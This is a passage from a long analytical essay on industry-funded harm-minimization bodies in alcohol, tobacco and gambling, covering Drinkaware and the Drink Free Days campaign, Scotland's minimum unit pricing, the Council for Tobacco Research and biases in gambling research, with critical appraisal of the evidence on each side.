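The alcohol industry set up DrinkWise, Drinkaware's Australian counterpart, in 2005. McCambridge and colleagues describe a board with both doctors and company members, and a budget and aims much like Drinkaware's. The main difference is that the Australian government began to fund DrinkWise in 2006. Critics say that DrinkWise lobbied for information programmes and opposed measures that would have hurt sales, even though public money might have made it more independent of the companies.

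Fifty-seven health experts and scientists wrote to the *Medical Journal of Australia* in 2009 to oppose further public funding of DrinkWise and to declare that they would take no money from it. DrinkWise then wrote to some of them individually, suggesting that their letter was defamatory. Two of the recipients are among McCambridge's co-authors, so this account comes from one side of the dispute. Still, a threat of legal action over a letter to a medical journal is hard to reconcile with a charity's educational purpose.

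The International Alliance for Responsible Drinking does not claim to be independent. It was formed in 2014, when the International Center for Alcohol Policies, a social aspects organization that large producers had founded in 1995, merged with their trade association. The heads of the biggest alcohol companies run it with a professional staff. Since its control is clear, it is more useful to examine what it advises national bodies to do.

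Madden, Bartlett and McCambridge (2023), in *Constructing public–private partnerships to undermine the public interest*, examined one piece of that advice, *Working Together*, a 24-page guide from 2015. They used critical discourse analysis, which examines how a text's wording supports the interests of some groups over others. They coded the guide line by line and counted 51 uses of "stakeholder", 13 of "trust" and 8 of "balance".

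The guide tells companies that they may lack "the necessary expertise or the credibility" to reduce harm effectively, and that partners can supply both. It suggests paying academics through third parties to "maintain distance and independence". It lists 29 examples of industry work, from drink-driving campaigns to marketing codes. None involves the price of alcohol, and the only ones that involve its availability concern children's access to it. The guide also warns that public health bodies may be difficult partners, because some of them support higher taxes and advertising bans.

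Madden and colleagues also put much weight on the guide's definition of a stakeholder as someone with an interest in keeping an organization's products viable. That definition reads like standard management language and is weak evidence of a plan. More generally, their method can show what a document recommends but not whether any company followed it. Still, advice that companies wrote for one another is better evidence of their aims than anything they wrote for the public, and here the aim was to gain credibility by association with others. A British campaign in 2018 shows how that can work.

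### The Drink Free Days emails

The Drink Free Days campaign encouraged drinkers aged 40 to 64 to go without alcohol on some days of the week. Drinkaware ran it jointly with Public Health England, then the government's public health agency, from September to November 2018 and again in early 2019. For *The Perils of Partnership*, Maani, van Schalkwyk and Petticrew (2024) made a freedom-of-information request for the correspondence and minutes of meetings between the agency's chief executive, Duncan Selbie, and three industry bodies: Drinkaware, the Portman Group and the International Alliance. They received 186 pages covering January 2015 to March 2019. They coded these by date, sender and topic and compared them with public statements.

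The Portman Group began the correspondence. It met the agency in January 2016 and wrote to Selbie in July about two concerns. One was a review of the evidence on alcohol policy, which would cover price, availability and marketing. The other was the new drinking guideline, which had cut the recommended limit for men to 14 units a week. The Portman Group complained that this had reclassified about 2.5 million men overnight from low-risk to increasing-risk drinkers.

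A second letter, in October 2016, concerned the agency's expert advisers. The Portman Group asked Selbie to publish their names and to give assurances that nobody with links to the temperance movement or the Institute of Alcohol Studies could join, and that no adviser had publicly campaigned for or against any of the policies under review. Maani, Petticrew and van Schalkwyk (2024) point out in *Following the science on public health partnerships* that this last condition would rule out almost every alcohol charity except those the industry funds. The Portman Group expected public support for its own work in return for supporting the agency's.

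These letters seem to have had little effect. The agency published its evidence review that December, and the guideline stayed at 14 units. But the contacts continued, and in October 2017 Selbie told the Portman Group that he wanted a relationship with the alcohol industry more like the one the agency had with food companies. By August 2018 the Portman Group's chair was writing enthusiastically about guidance the two organizations were developing together.

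Drinkaware was holding talks with the agency at the same time. Selbie met Drinkaware's chief executive in July 2017 and agreed to look for chances to put both logos on the same material. In May 2018 they settled on a multi-year campaign. The agency could not promise cash, but it offered its marketing skills and its One You health brand, and Drinkaware brought what Selbie called "significant moneys". They announced the partnership at Drinkaware's conference.

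The agency does not seem to have consulted its own alcohol advisers. They objected to the partnership with Drinkaware, as did alcohol charities and the Association of Directors of Public Health. Drinkaware wrote to the association's president insisting that it was "a totally independent body". On 29 August, Selbie met a board representing about 50 medical colleges, charities and other organizations, who strongly urged him to pull out. He wrote to Drinkaware that day that withdrawal was "not going to happen". He told the *British Medical Journal* that working with Drinkaware was not working with the alcohol industry, though his agency was also working with the Portman Group at the time.

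The emails also show the agency pressing Drinkaware to change. A week before the launch, Selbie asked it to correct its wording on alcohol and cancer, and the two organizations then agreed to commission a joint review of its website. Selbie complained that the site seemed to give only part of the evidence, for example on price. Drinkaware accepted the review but insisted on proposing the terms and having the recommendations go to its own board. After the launch, the agency also tried to help Drinkaware deal with critics. A member of its staff suggested adding a link to the evidence review on Drinkaware's homepage, which would help to silence "these ivory tower professors".

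Drinkaware benefited from the campaign. In its survey of more than 2,000 adults that December, 34% said the partnership made the charity more credible and 55% thought it improved its reputation. Many people who searched for the campaign online ended up on Drinkaware's website instead of the campaign's. When the Scottish government consulted on minimum pricing in 2022, the Portman Group cited Drink Free Days, "in co-operation with the UK Government", as an example of how the industry was already reducing harm.

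Maani and colleagues argue that the campaign served the industry by promoting days off instead of the 14-unit guideline, which has never had a national campaign. The emails support this only weakly. They contain no instruction from a donor and no evidence that Drinkaware and the Portman Group agreed a plan. The researchers asked only for the chief executive's dealings with these bodies, so they lack conversations inside Drinkaware and the drinks companies, and most of what people said in meetings. There is also no sign that the agency would have run a campaign on the guideline if Drinkaware had not existed, and the official advice itself includes taking days off. Petticrew also has a stake in this, since he co-chaired the committee that revised the guideline the Portman Group was attacking.

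The emails show how hard it became for the agency to leave the partnership. Selbie went ahead with it even though he knew that most of the field opposed it and that Drinkaware's website had problems.

His decision probably lost the campaign some support. In *Local Government Stakeholder Perceptions of Legitimacy and Conflict of Interest* (2022), a study that Public Health England paid for, Walls, Hawkins and Durrance-Bagale asked all 118 directors of public health in English local government about the campaign. Only 25 replied, of whom 11 had promoted it and 13 had not. Ten thought it wrong for the agency to work with Drinkaware on the campaign, and six thought it legitimate. One director said in an interview that colleagues had been horrified and had asked others not to promote it. But only five of the 25 said that Drinkaware's involvement had affected their decision whether to promote it.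 Others were short of staff or had campaigns of their own to run. With so few replies, the study is better evidence of why people objected than of how many did.

### How a voluntary body can affect a law

If a harm-minimization body makes a law less likely, it probably does so by changing what ministers think the problem is and what they think is already being done about it. Events in England in 2025 illustrate this. On 25 June, newspapers reported that the government's ten-year health plan would restrict alcohol marketing, and the health department confirmed that it was considering partial restrictions. The plan came out on 4 July without them. For *Now you see it, now you don't*, Thompson and Severi requested the industry's letters to ministers from that period. They received 47 documents and classified the arguments in the 22 that concerned the plan, reading each one twice.

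The health secretary received at least ten letters within five days. Several presented alcohol harm as the problem of a high-risk minority. The Portman Group called the restrictions "disproportionate and ill-targeted" and asked for measures aimed at heavy drinkers. This argument is partly true, because harm is concentrated among heavy drinkers. But more than 10 million people in England drink above the guideline, and most people who die from alcohol are not dependent on it, so treating only the dependent minority would not address much of the harm.

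The letters also offered voluntary action as the alternative, citing the Portman Group's code, Drinkaware and the advertising regulator as proof that the existing system worked. The Portman Group noted that 78% of adults in England either drank within the guideline or did not drink, and credited industry schemes and self-regulation with much of the shift to moderation. Deaths from alcohol were at a record high at the time, but neither fact shows what the schemes achieved.

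A third way to affect a law is to take part in writing it. The 2006 memorandum made Drinkaware a partner of government, and a 2009 addendum called it the main non-governmental vehicle for educating the public about alcohol. A Department of Health official regularly observed its board meetings. Research cited by Maani and colleagues found that during the Responsibility Deal, the 2011 agreement between government and companies, charities that complained about the deal's direction had more difficulty seeing policymakers than companies did. Few organizations have this kind of position. *The alcohol industry, charities and policy influence in the UK* (2014) searched charity registers and found only five charities that were both funded by the industry and active in alcohol policy. Drinkaware was the only social aspects organization among them.

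Companies have sometimes said openly that they hope to prevent regulation. In 281 company documents and media reports, Yoon and Lam found a statement by the brewer AB InBev that by following its voluntary marketing code "we protect our business from future regulatory restrictions". The 2013 review of Drinkaware reported that funders expected criticism and stricter legislation if they did not pay.

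That is good evidence of motive, but it is much harder to show that a voluntary body delayed a law. In 2025 the companies wrote to ministers about jobs, trade with the United States and the cost of new packaging rules as well as about Drinkaware, and several wrote to the business department and the Treasury. Ministers may have dropped the restrictions for economic reasons without considering voluntary bodies. Some departments didn't release all their letters, and letters can't show what persuaded their readers. Given the timing, the industry's lobbying probably mattered, but the timing is little help in judging how much the voluntary bodies contributed to it.

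### Scotland's minimum price

Scotland offers a partial test because it adopted minimum unit pricing and England did not. Under this policy, shops and bars may not sell alcohol below a set price per unit, which mainly raises the price of cheap, strong drinks. The Scottish Parliament passed the law in 2012. The UK government promised the same for England that year but had abandoned the idea by 2013. Sarah Wollaston, a Conservative MP, blamed industry lobbying.

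Drinkaware and the Portman Group worked in both countries, so their existence alone cannot explain the difference. McCambridge and colleagues attribute it to politics, since the party governing Scotland had no close relationship with the alcohol industry. But Drinkaware was also much closer to the government in London, which complicates the comparison. In the two years before the 2013 review, a Scottish official attended only one of its board meetings. A voluntary body may matter most where ministers already want a reason not to act.

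In Scotland, a lawsuit by the Scotch Whisky Association, a trade body, delayed the law setting a minimum price for alcohol. The association argued that the law broke European trade rules. It lost, but the minimum price of 50p a unit did not take effect until May 2018. While it was fighting the law, the association also supported alcohol education, telling the reviewers of Drinkaware that the charity needed secure funding for at least five years.

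Public Health Scotland, the national health agency, published its final evaluation in 2023. It compared trends in Scotland and England before and after the minimum price took effect, up to the end of 2020. It estimated that the policy cut deaths wholly caused by alcohol by 13.4%, or about 156 a year, with a plausible range of 8.3% to 18.4%. Hospital admissions wholly caused by alcohol fell by an estimated 4.1%, but the range was from a fall of 8.3% to a rise of 0.3%, so the policy may have had no effect on them. Alcohol sales fell by about 3%.

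Opponents of the policy, including the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, objected that deaths had risen. Scotland recorded 1,120 deaths wholly caused by alcohol in 2017 and 1,276 in 2022. The evaluators replied that deaths would have risen further without the minimum price, as they did in England. Their estimate that the policy prevented 156 deaths therefore depends on England being a good guide to what would have happened in Scotland. The last nine months of the data also fall in the pandemic, which changed how people drank in both countries. The evaluation found only limited evidence that people dependent on alcohol drank less. The estimate for deaths is probably the best available, but it comes from a model rather than a direct count of deaths prevented.

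If the law had started a year after it passed and had worked equally well from the beginning, it would have prevented roughly 780 deaths during the five years lost in court. If a minimum price in England would also cut alcohol deaths by 13.4%, then for every percentage point by which a voluntary body makes that law less likely, its own programmes would have to prevent 0.134% of alcohol deaths, or about one in 750, to offset the expected loss of life. If it makes the law ten points less likely, they would have to prevent about one in 75. No one has measured how much Drinkaware changed the chances of such a law in England. It may have had no effect, since ministers had many other reasons to drop the policy.

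### The case for working with the industry

Defenders of these bodies first argue that they reach drinkers. Drinkaware reported in 2018 that its website had about 10 million visits a year. Its donors print the address on bottles and advertisements, and the 2013 review valued this help at £20 million a year, four times what they gave in cash. A health charity would struggle to buy that much exposure. Some of the local officials whom Walls and colleagues interviewed thought that, after years of budget cuts, the realistic alternative to Drink Free Days was no campaign at all.

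Drinkaware's medical advisers defended its independence after *Alcohol Industry CSR Organisations*, a comparative study of Twitter activity, grouped the charity with industry public relations bodies. In a published *Comment* (Sim, Chick and colleagues, 2019), the advisers called the label highly misleading and challenged anyone to explain how encouraging people to drink less could protect the alcohol market. Such a campaign could protect the market by heading off a stronger law. But the advisers were right that critics too often infer a body's purpose from its funding.

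Governments have also endorsed partnership. Britain's 2012 alcohol strategy gave Drinkaware a central role, and the charity is still a partner of the health department in England. In 2010 the World Health Organization's global strategy encouraged alcohol businesses to consider how to reduce harm "within their core roles" as makers and sellers of drink. The International Alliance's guide cites the strategy as support for joint projects with public bodies. That stretches the text, because educating the public and advising ministers are not part of a brewer's core role. The phrase would cover a publican refusing to serve drunk customers. In 2022 the WHO's member states adopted a stronger plan for carrying out the strategy.

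The industry's supporters fairly complain that some critics would reject any body that alcohol companies pay for. In *Alcohol industry conflicts of interest*, Petticrew, van Schalkwyk and Knai (2025) want Drinkaware and DrinkWise disbanded, as similar tobacco bodies were, and call academics and doctors who lend them their expertise unethical. They have a reason for this position, since the industry depends on heavy drinkers for much of its revenue. But no reform of the board could satisfy them, so a charity can't win them over by improving, and their opposition to a particular body is little evidence of how it behaves.

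Other critics would accept the industry's money but object to its control. The Alcohol Health Alliance told the 2013 review that companies could keep funding Drinkaware through a blind trust, as long as they had no seats on the board and no say over the campaigns. One local official later interviewed by Walls and colleagues was also happy for companies to give the government money for campaigns, as long as the companies did not direct them. Drinkaware still collects donations directly from companies.

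## Which research the industry's money pays for

Industry money can bias a study's results, making them untrue. It can also skew which questions researchers study, so that a large body of accurate work leaves out whatever the industry doesn't want examined. Journals and peer reviewers check studies one at a time, so they have some chance of catching a biased result but almost none of noticing a missing question.

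Suppose a funder pays for 100 unbiased studies of gambling harm. Ninety examine gamblers' personal traits, such as impulsiveness, and ten examine product design, such as the speed of a slot game. Suppose also that traits and design each add half a point to a person's harm score. A single study estimates either effect with a standard error of one point, and averaging n studies reduces that error to 1/√n. The table shows what a reviewer who pooled the studies would typically find.

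| How the funder divides 100 studies | Subject | Standard error | Estimated effect, with 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 and 10 | Traits (90 studies) | 0.11 | 0.5 (0.29 to 0.71) |
| 90 and 10 | Design (10 studies) | 0.32 | 0.5 (−0.12 to 1.12) |
| 50 and 50 | Either subject (50 studies) | 0.14 | 0.5 (0.22 to 0.78) |

With the lopsided portfolio, the reviewer would correctly report strong evidence that traits matter and no clear evidence that design does, since the range for design's effect includes zero. A minister who read that review would fund therapy for impulsive people and leave the slot games as they are. No study in either portfolio contains a false result, but only the even split shows both effects clearly.

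Even a disinterested funder might end up with more studies of gamblers' traits than of games, because researchers can measure impulsiveness with a questionnaire but need the company's help to run an experiment on a real slot game. An imbalance is a reason to ask who chose the research questions, but it doesn't prove that anyone meant to mislead.

### The Council for Tobacco Research

The body that Hill and Knowlton set up for the American cigarette makers is the best-documented case, because lawsuits opened its files. The companies announced it in January 1954 in a full-page advertisement that ran in more than 400 newspapers. The text survives in a litigation paper headed *Jan. 4, 1954*. The companies promised to support research "into all phases of tobacco use and health", led by a scientist of national repute and guided by a board of scientists "disinterested in the cigarette industry".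 They also said they believed cigarettes were "not injurious to health", so they had taken a position on the question before funding any research through the new body.

The Tobacco Industry Research Committee, renamed the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964, funded much respectable science. Harmon McAllister, its last scientific director, testified for the tobacco companies in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (*Joint Defendants' Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D.*) that the council made 1,335 grants over its lifetime to about 1,200 lead researchers at some 300 institutions. It spent about $317 million, and its grants led to at least 6,400 publications, nearly all in peer-reviewed journals. *Science* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* were among the journals that published the most. Most of these figures come from the council's annual reports, and one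 can accept them and still think the council did harm.

The council's choice of questions was the problem. TobaccoTactics' *Influencing Science Case Studies* describes a committee that looked for other explanations of cancer instead of exploring the link with smoking. The choice of director may have been enough to tilt the programme towards those explanations. Clarence Cook Little, director from 1954 until his death in 1971, was a distinguished cancer researcher and one of the first to identify genetics as a possible factor in the disease. A sincere geneticist will tend to find genetics proposals interesting, so companies that want research on causes of cancer other than smoking don't have to corrupt a scientist if they can find an eminent one who already wants to do that research.

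Waiting for scientists to propose projects has a similar effect. In 1968, an official of the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency, said that it had received few proposals "right on target" for smoking and health. He thought the best way to get specific answers was to commission the work. The council did commission some from about 1970, signing around 30 contracts worth $15 million, of which $12 million went to one laboratory that ran large smoke-inhalation experiments. These contracts included the council's most direct tests of whether smoke causes disease, but made up less than 5% of its research spending.

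Robert Heimann, the president of American Tobacco, complained that contract research betrayed the council's promise of objectivity, because independent scientists were supposed to direct the programme. The council's chairman replied that its scientific board reviewed every contract. Whatever Heimann intended, without contract research the council would have had to wait for someone else to propose the experiments that most threatened his company. In 1980 a committee of the scientific board decided to let the last contract with the inhalation laboratory expire.

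#### The lawyers' projects

From 1966 the council also paid for "special projects", which the companies' lawyers chose and directed without screening by the council's scientific board. SourceWatch's *CTR Special Projects* quotes the findings of the federal judge Gladys Kessler, who put the companies' payments at $18.3 million up to October 1990. The projects' main purpose was to find and prepare friendly witnesses for lawsuits and congressional hearings. In a January 1966 letter, an industry lawyer sorted research into "adversary needs", "defensive needs" and basic research.

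In 1978 the council's board, made up of company representatives, also authorized its legal counsel to check that projects funded by ordinary grants fell within the council's permitted activities. McAllister acknowledged in testimony that, for several years afterwards, a lawyer who also represented one or more of the companies reviewed some of the applications.

In a memo from the same year, Ernest Pepples, the chief lawyer at Brown & Williamson, told his chairman that the council had begun as "a public relations effort". He added that the industry was also using special projects to recruit researchers and doctors "who might serve as industry witnesses". Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* quotes this memo and describes other work that law firms paid for directly, including studies of how genes, stress and low-protein diets affect health. These are legitimate research subjects,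 but the studies would also help a lawyer argue that something other than cigarettes had made a smoker ill.

The special projects cost only about 6% as much as the rest of the council's research. But the respectability of that other research probably made the special projects more valuable. Because the council also funded leading medical schools, a witness with one of its grants looked more like a scientist than a hired expert. The judge found that the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby, quoted such people as if they were independent without mentioning who paid them.

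#### A second institute, and some biased results

The questions were even more plainly skewed at the Center for Indoor Air Research, which three cigarette companies founded in 1988. By then the threat to the industry was second-hand smoke. From 1989 to 1993 the center spent $11.2 million on projects that outside scientists had reviewed, and 70% of those projects examined indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke. It spent another $4.0 million on projects that its board of tobacco executives had approved. Nearly two-thirds of those concerned second-hand smoke, but most measured people's exposure to it rather than its effects on them. Bero suggests that the companies wanted figures to support their argument that exposure was too low to matter. Even if the scientific reviewers judged every proposal fairly, the center would have learned little about whether second-hand smoke made people ill.

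Tobacco money distorted results as well. Bero describes an analysis of 106 review articles on the health effects of second-hand smoke. The odds that a review found no harm were about 90 times higher if its author had ties to the tobacco industry, and the quality of the reviews did not explain the difference. A tobacco industry law firm managed a Japanese study of smokers' spouses, and an industry consultant published the results as sole author. One of the original Japanese investigators, who had kept the data, later reported that the published analysis left out figures that went against its conclusion.

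Bero had funding from the American Cancer Society and a Californian tobacco research programme, so was hardly neutral. Bero reports that, across industries, company-funded research tends to reach conclusions that suit the company, but its methods are not consistently worse than those of other research, which is awkward for the industry's critics. Checking a study's methods is therefore a poor way to find out whether its funder influenced it.

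#### How it closed

For most of the council's existence, outsiders could read its annual reports and its grantees' papers but not its lawyers' letters. That changed in the mid-1990s, when whistle-blowers released internal documents. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) used documents from an anonymous source, Congress and a former officer of British American Tobacco. Lawsuits then forced the release of millions more pages.

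Lawsuits also closed the council. It stopped making new grants in the spring of 1997, as the companies negotiated with several American states. A settlement with Minnesota in May 1998 required it to close, and it formally dissolved that November. A national settlement the same year also ended the Center for Indoor Air Research and the Tobacco Institute. Kessler (2006) ruled in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* that the companies had carried out a scheme to defraud consumers, and an appeals court upheld the relevant parts in 2009. According to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*, the ruling barred American tobacco companies from re-creating the closed bodies in form or function. Philip Morris had already started a research programme in 2000 with much the same structure as the indoor air center, and three of its six scientific advisers had worked with that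 center.

The council has since become a standard warning for other industries, including AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of tobacco to argue for transparency. But the council is an extreme case, because few funders sell a product that kills so many of its users, and few have had their lawyers choose experiments.

An industry can also influence which questions researchers ask without paying for the research. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* compares two American government programmes of the 1970s. The dental institute's programme concentrated on making sugar less damaging to teeth, and the cancer institute's on developing a safer cigarette. The cancer institute had a sensible reason for inviting tobacco companies onto its planning committee, since they knew the product and would have to make any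 new one. But a committee that includes cigarette makers is more likely to ask how people can smoke safely than how to get them to stop. The two industries were also connected through Robert Hockett, the first scientific director of the sugar industry's research foundation, whom the tobacco industry's research committee hired in 1954.

### The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World

Safer products were also central to the tobacco industry's next large research body. In September 2017 Philip Morris International, which sells Marlboro outside the United States, promised a new Foundation for a Smoke-Free World about $80 million a year for twelve years. The total of $960 million is roughly three times what the Council for Tobacco Research spent on grants and contracts in 45 years, not adjusted for inflation. The foundation's first president was Derek Yach, who had helped develop the international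 tobacco control treaty while at the World Health Organization.

The foundation's stated safeguards were better than the council's. It was a separate charity with its own board, it disclosed its funder from the start, and its rules gave the company no say over its research agenda, grants or what its grantees published. The World Health Organization still refused to work with it and urged governments to do the same. It argued that a company that really wanted a smoke-free world would support measures already known to work, such as higher taxes and advertising bans.

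Those measures were largely missing from the foundation's programme, which concentrated on helping smokers to quit or switch to less harmful products, and on finding other crops for tobacco farmers. Philip Morris International was investing heavily in heated tobacco, which it sells as an alternative to cigarettes, so research on switching could help its business, while research on tobacco taxes could only hurt it. Studies of switching may well be accurate and useful to smokers who can't quit. The company could get a suitable agenda without a vote on the board, because it knew the foundation's purpose before agreeing to fund it.

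The company also controlled how much it gave. In 2020 it cut its annual payments by about half, and in 2023 the two sides ended the agreement with a final payment of $122.5 million. The foundation then adopted a policy of accepting no more tobacco industry money, and in 2024 it changed its name to Global Action to End Smoking. Many tobacco researchers still treat it as an industry body because it still spends the industry's money. However, the company can no longer threaten to pay less next year. A lump sum gives a charity more freedom than an annual donation, provided its trustees are willing to use it to take up new questions.

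### Gambling research

The main industry-funded body that supports gambling research is the International Center for Responsible Gaming, an American charity that takes donations from casino companies and equipment makers. It began in 1996 as the National Center for Responsible Gaming. Industry executives sit on its board, but they do not decide who gets grants. Outside researchers score the applications using a procedure modelled on the National Institutes of Health's, and a scientific advisory board oversees the awards.

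This arrangement protects well against an executive who wants to reward a friendly professor or block a particular study, but much less well against a skewed choice of research questions. The Council for Tobacco Research also had eminent reviewers, but they could only rank the proposals they received. Critics have long complained that the center's grants favour the biology and psychology of gamblers over the design of gambling machines. If they are right, peer review would not correct the imbalance unless the reviewers also chose which subjects to invite proposals on. Where a regulator provides part of the funding, as with the Health Effects Institute in air pollution, the companies at least have to share that choice.

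#### Do the results differ by funder?

*Treatment of harmful gambling* (Seel, Jones and colleagues, 2024) summarizes several studies that compared industry-funded gambling research with other gambling research. Their findings are fairly reassuring about bias in results. Industry-funded studies were no more likely than others to confirm their hypotheses. In a follow-up on "responsible gambling" research, Ladouceur and colleagues found no difference by funder in study design, including the outcomes measured and the use of a comparison group.

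Louderback and colleagues examined 500 gambling studies published between 2016 and 2019. Only 32 (6.4%) included a power analysis, a calculation of how many participants a study needs to detect an effect. Industry-funded studies were more likely to include one, especially if they were experiments. Seel and colleagues suggest that researchers who take industry money may feel more need to look objective. Industry-funded papers were also more likely to declare possible conflicts of interest.

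Some of the researchers behind these comparisons have taken gambling money themselves. Lottery operators have supported Ladouceur's work on responsible gambling, and the betting companies Entain and DraftKings have funded Louderback's research group, the Division on Addiction at Cambridge Health Alliance in Massachusetts. This funding is a reason for someone else to repeat the counts, which would not be difficult, but the counts are still decent evidence against the crude charge that gambling companies buy false findings.

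But these comparisons do not test whether the industry skews the questions. The invented portfolio of 90 studies of traits and ten of design would pass, because its studies are all sound and the comparisons ignore their subjects. Counting confirmed hypotheses is also a weak test of whether results favour the industry. It treats a study confirming that spending limits help gamblers, which is good news for a casino, the same as one confirming that faster games cause bigger losses, which is bad news. A comparison of published papers also cannot include studies that companies never agreed to fund or supply with data.

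Studies are also hard to sort by funder. *Responsible product design to mitigate excessive gambling*, a 2021 review of safer gambling products, checked each funder's website and counted the International Center for Responsible Gaming as industry money. A reviewer who saw only the word "charity" might have counted the same studies as independent, which would make any real difference between the two groups look smaller. Some researchers on independently funded studies have also received industry money. The British Academy and the Leverhulme Trust funded *Tracking online searches for gambling activities and operators in the United Kingdom*, but four of its authors declared past or current funding from GambleAware or the International Center. Many other papers don't name a funder. Of the eight British treatment studies that Seel and colleagues reviewed, only two did.

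#### What research without industry money asks

Recent reviews suggest that independent funding doesn't always go to the questions companies would avoid. *A scoping review of routinely collected linked data in research on gambling* (Boering, Jones and colleagues, 2025) covers 17 studies that linked official records, such as hospital and employment registers, for about 2.1 million people. None had industry funding, although nine reported conflicts of interest. The reviewers think researchers should avoid industry money. None of the studies was about the design of gambling products. Twelve looked at what happens to people who gamble, including suicide, crime and unemployment, and the other five looked at risk factors such as ethnicity and occupation.

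The likely explanation is that researchers have trouble getting data about the games. A national register records a person's diagnosis, job and age, but not which slot game they played or how fast it ran. Gambling companies hold that information. So even researchers who refuse the industry's money may end up studying gamblers instead of games, unless a regulator makes the companies share their data. This also weakens the case against the International Center for Responsible Gaming, because its focus on personal traits could result from the data available to researchers as well as from the donors' wishes.

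Seel and colleagues searched for studies published from 2000 to the start of 2023 that evaluated treatment for gambling problems in the United Kingdom. They found eight, none of which was an experiment. Four reviewed old clinic records, and two described a single patient each. So in more than twenty years of voluntary funding, nobody had published a randomized trial of a gambling treatment on British patients, even though GambleAware spent most of its money on treatment.

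The gambling companies had little apparent reason to want this gap. A trial of therapy threatens their revenue much less than a study of product design, and they could have publicized a good result. Lack of money is a more likely cause than capture. Seel and colleagues cite the argument that Britain's failure to impose a levy held such research back, and note that places with levies or earmarked gambling taxes, such as Australia, may have produced more of it. Britain now has a levy, and UK Research and Innovation decides how much of the research money goes to treatment trials and how much to studies of game design.

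## What the public is told, and whether the messages work

Drinkers and gamblers are much more likely to come across a harm-minimization body's work on a health website, a poster or the last line of an advertisement than in a research paper. These messages can be inaccurate, and even accurate ones may not reduce how much people drink or bet.

### What alcohol bodies said about cancer

Drinking increases the risk of at least seven kinds of cancer, including breast and bowel cancer, which are among the most common. The risk of breast cancer starts to rise even at low levels of drinking, though only slightly. Cancer is a good subject for testing an industry-funded website because a warning about breast cancer applies to any woman who has a glass of wine most evenings, while a warning about drunk driving applies only to a minority of customers.

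Petticrew, Maani Hessari and colleagues (2018), in *How alcohol industry organisations mislead the public about alcohol and cancer*, searched for all the information that 27 industry organizations gave the public about cancer in late 2016. One website would not open, leaving 26 organizations, of which 21 were social aspects organizations or similar bodies and five were producers. Two researchers independently extracted the text and sorted it into 15 codes, and a third settled disagreements. The team judged that 24 of the 26 organizations made significant omissions or misrepresentations.

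That total combines faults of very different seriousness, as the table shows. An organization could have several of them.

| Fault identified by Petticrew and colleagues | Organizations |
|---|---|
| Denied a link between alcohol and at least one cancer | 5 |
| Left out cancer, or particular cancers, while discussing other health risks | 18 |
| Stated or implied that the risk of some common cancers comes only with heavy drinking | 12 |
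| Played down alcohol by listing many other risk factors | 8 |
| Gave no information, or misleading information, on breast cancer | 21 |
| Gave no information, or misleading information, on bowel cancer | 22 |

Some of the statements were plainly false. Éduc'alcool, the social aspects organization in Quebec, denied that anyone had shown that moderate drinking causes breast cancer. The Wine Information Council suggested that wine might protect against it. Other faults were omissions that would be easy to miss. DrinkWise's interactive picture of the body had links for the liver, bowel, skin and several other organs, but not for the breast. A website run by the drinks company Diageo listed brain damage and death among the effects of alcohol, but not cancer.

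The counts are less exact than they look. The two coders' agreement had a kappa of 0.4, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This mediocre score suggests that another pair of researchers would have filled in the table somewhat differently. The study also had no comparison group, as Petticrew and colleagues did not check how often government and charity websites leave things out too.

A later paper by some of the same researchers, *Pregnancy, Fertility, Breastfeeding, and Alcohol Consumption* (Lim, Van Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2019), compared the websites of 23 industry-funded bodies with those of 19 public health organizations. The industry-funded sites were less likely to state that no amount of alcohol is safe in pregnancy, and more likely to stress scientific uncertainty and other possible causes of harm. So they seem to be worse than the others, at least on pregnancy.

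### The replies, and what changed

The International Alliance for Responsible Drinking disagreed with the cancer study's conclusions and told reporters that it stood by its information, according to SBS's *Industry distorts alcohol cancer risk*. Drinkaware's research staff and medical advisers gave a much better answer in *Accuracy of alcohol and breast cancer risk information on Drinkaware’s website* (Larsen, Wallace and colleagues, 2018). The study had quoted one paragraph from Drinkaware's page on breast cancer and criticized it for listing sex, age and family history as risk factors without acknowledging alcohol's effect. The staff and advisers pointed out that earlier paragraphs on the same page told readers that alcohol increases the risk by 7–12% for every 10 grams a day, a little over one British unit.

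Drinkaware had the stronger case in that argument. A reader who started at the top of the page would have learned about the risk, and the critics had the whole page, since they printed it in their supplementary material. But emails obtained by Maani and colleagues show that Public Health England wanted the website corrected before Drink Free Days, to say that alcohol causes cancer and doesn't merely contribute to it.

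Éduc'alcool also replied, in Nadeau and Sacy (2018), *Educ'alcool response to Petticrew et al*. The critics stood by their charges in Petticrew, Maani Hessari and colleagues (2018), *The strategies of alcohol industry SAPROs*. By 2022 the two sides were arguing about heart disease. Éduc'alcool's director produced a table to show that his organization did publish the facts. Petticrew, van Schalkwyk and colleagues (2022), in *Educ’ Alcool’s misinformation*, answered that the table was in a PDF report, and that they had studied the web pages ordinary people would read. Both sides could be right, because an organization can publish an accurate report that hardly anyone opens while its popular pages stay vague.

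The closest thing to a re-check is *Do alcohol industry-funded organisations act to correct misinformation?* (Mitchell, Baker and colleagues, 2025), which covers pregnancy rather than cancer. The researchers examined pages they had saved in the summer of 2022 from seven of the websites that Lim and colleagues had criticized. Five had some advice for consumers about alcohol and pregnancy. The researchers found none on the websites of the American body and the International Alliance. Only the South African and Irish bodies stated directly that no amount of alcohol is safe during pregnancy.

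Mitchell and colleagues conclude that misinformation remained, but some of their examples are weak. They fault Drinkaware for putting its advice not to drink near the end of a paragraph, although the paragraph gave the official British guidance almost word for word. They also count bad search tools as misinformation. On the American site, a search for "fertility" brought up a page containing "fertilized", which looks more like a software flaw than an attempt to mislead. Éduc'alcool's page is harder to excuse because it told a woman who enjoys wine with a meal that there was no evidence of harm from an occasional drink, and only afterwards said that abstaining was the safest choice.

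Small differences in wording can matter. DrinkWise's voluntary bottle label read "it is safest not to drink while pregnant". *Influencing and implementing mandatory alcohol pregnancy warning labels* describes New Zealand research in which 38% of consumers took this to mean that drinking some alcohol would be all right. British official advice uses much the same phrase, so governments can write weak warnings too, but they can at least make companies print them. The review *Alcohol Health Warning Labels* reports that about a third of Australian alcohol products carried a warning under the voluntary scheme, usually on the back and covering less than 5% of the label. Australia and New Zealand have since made a pregnancy warning compulsory.

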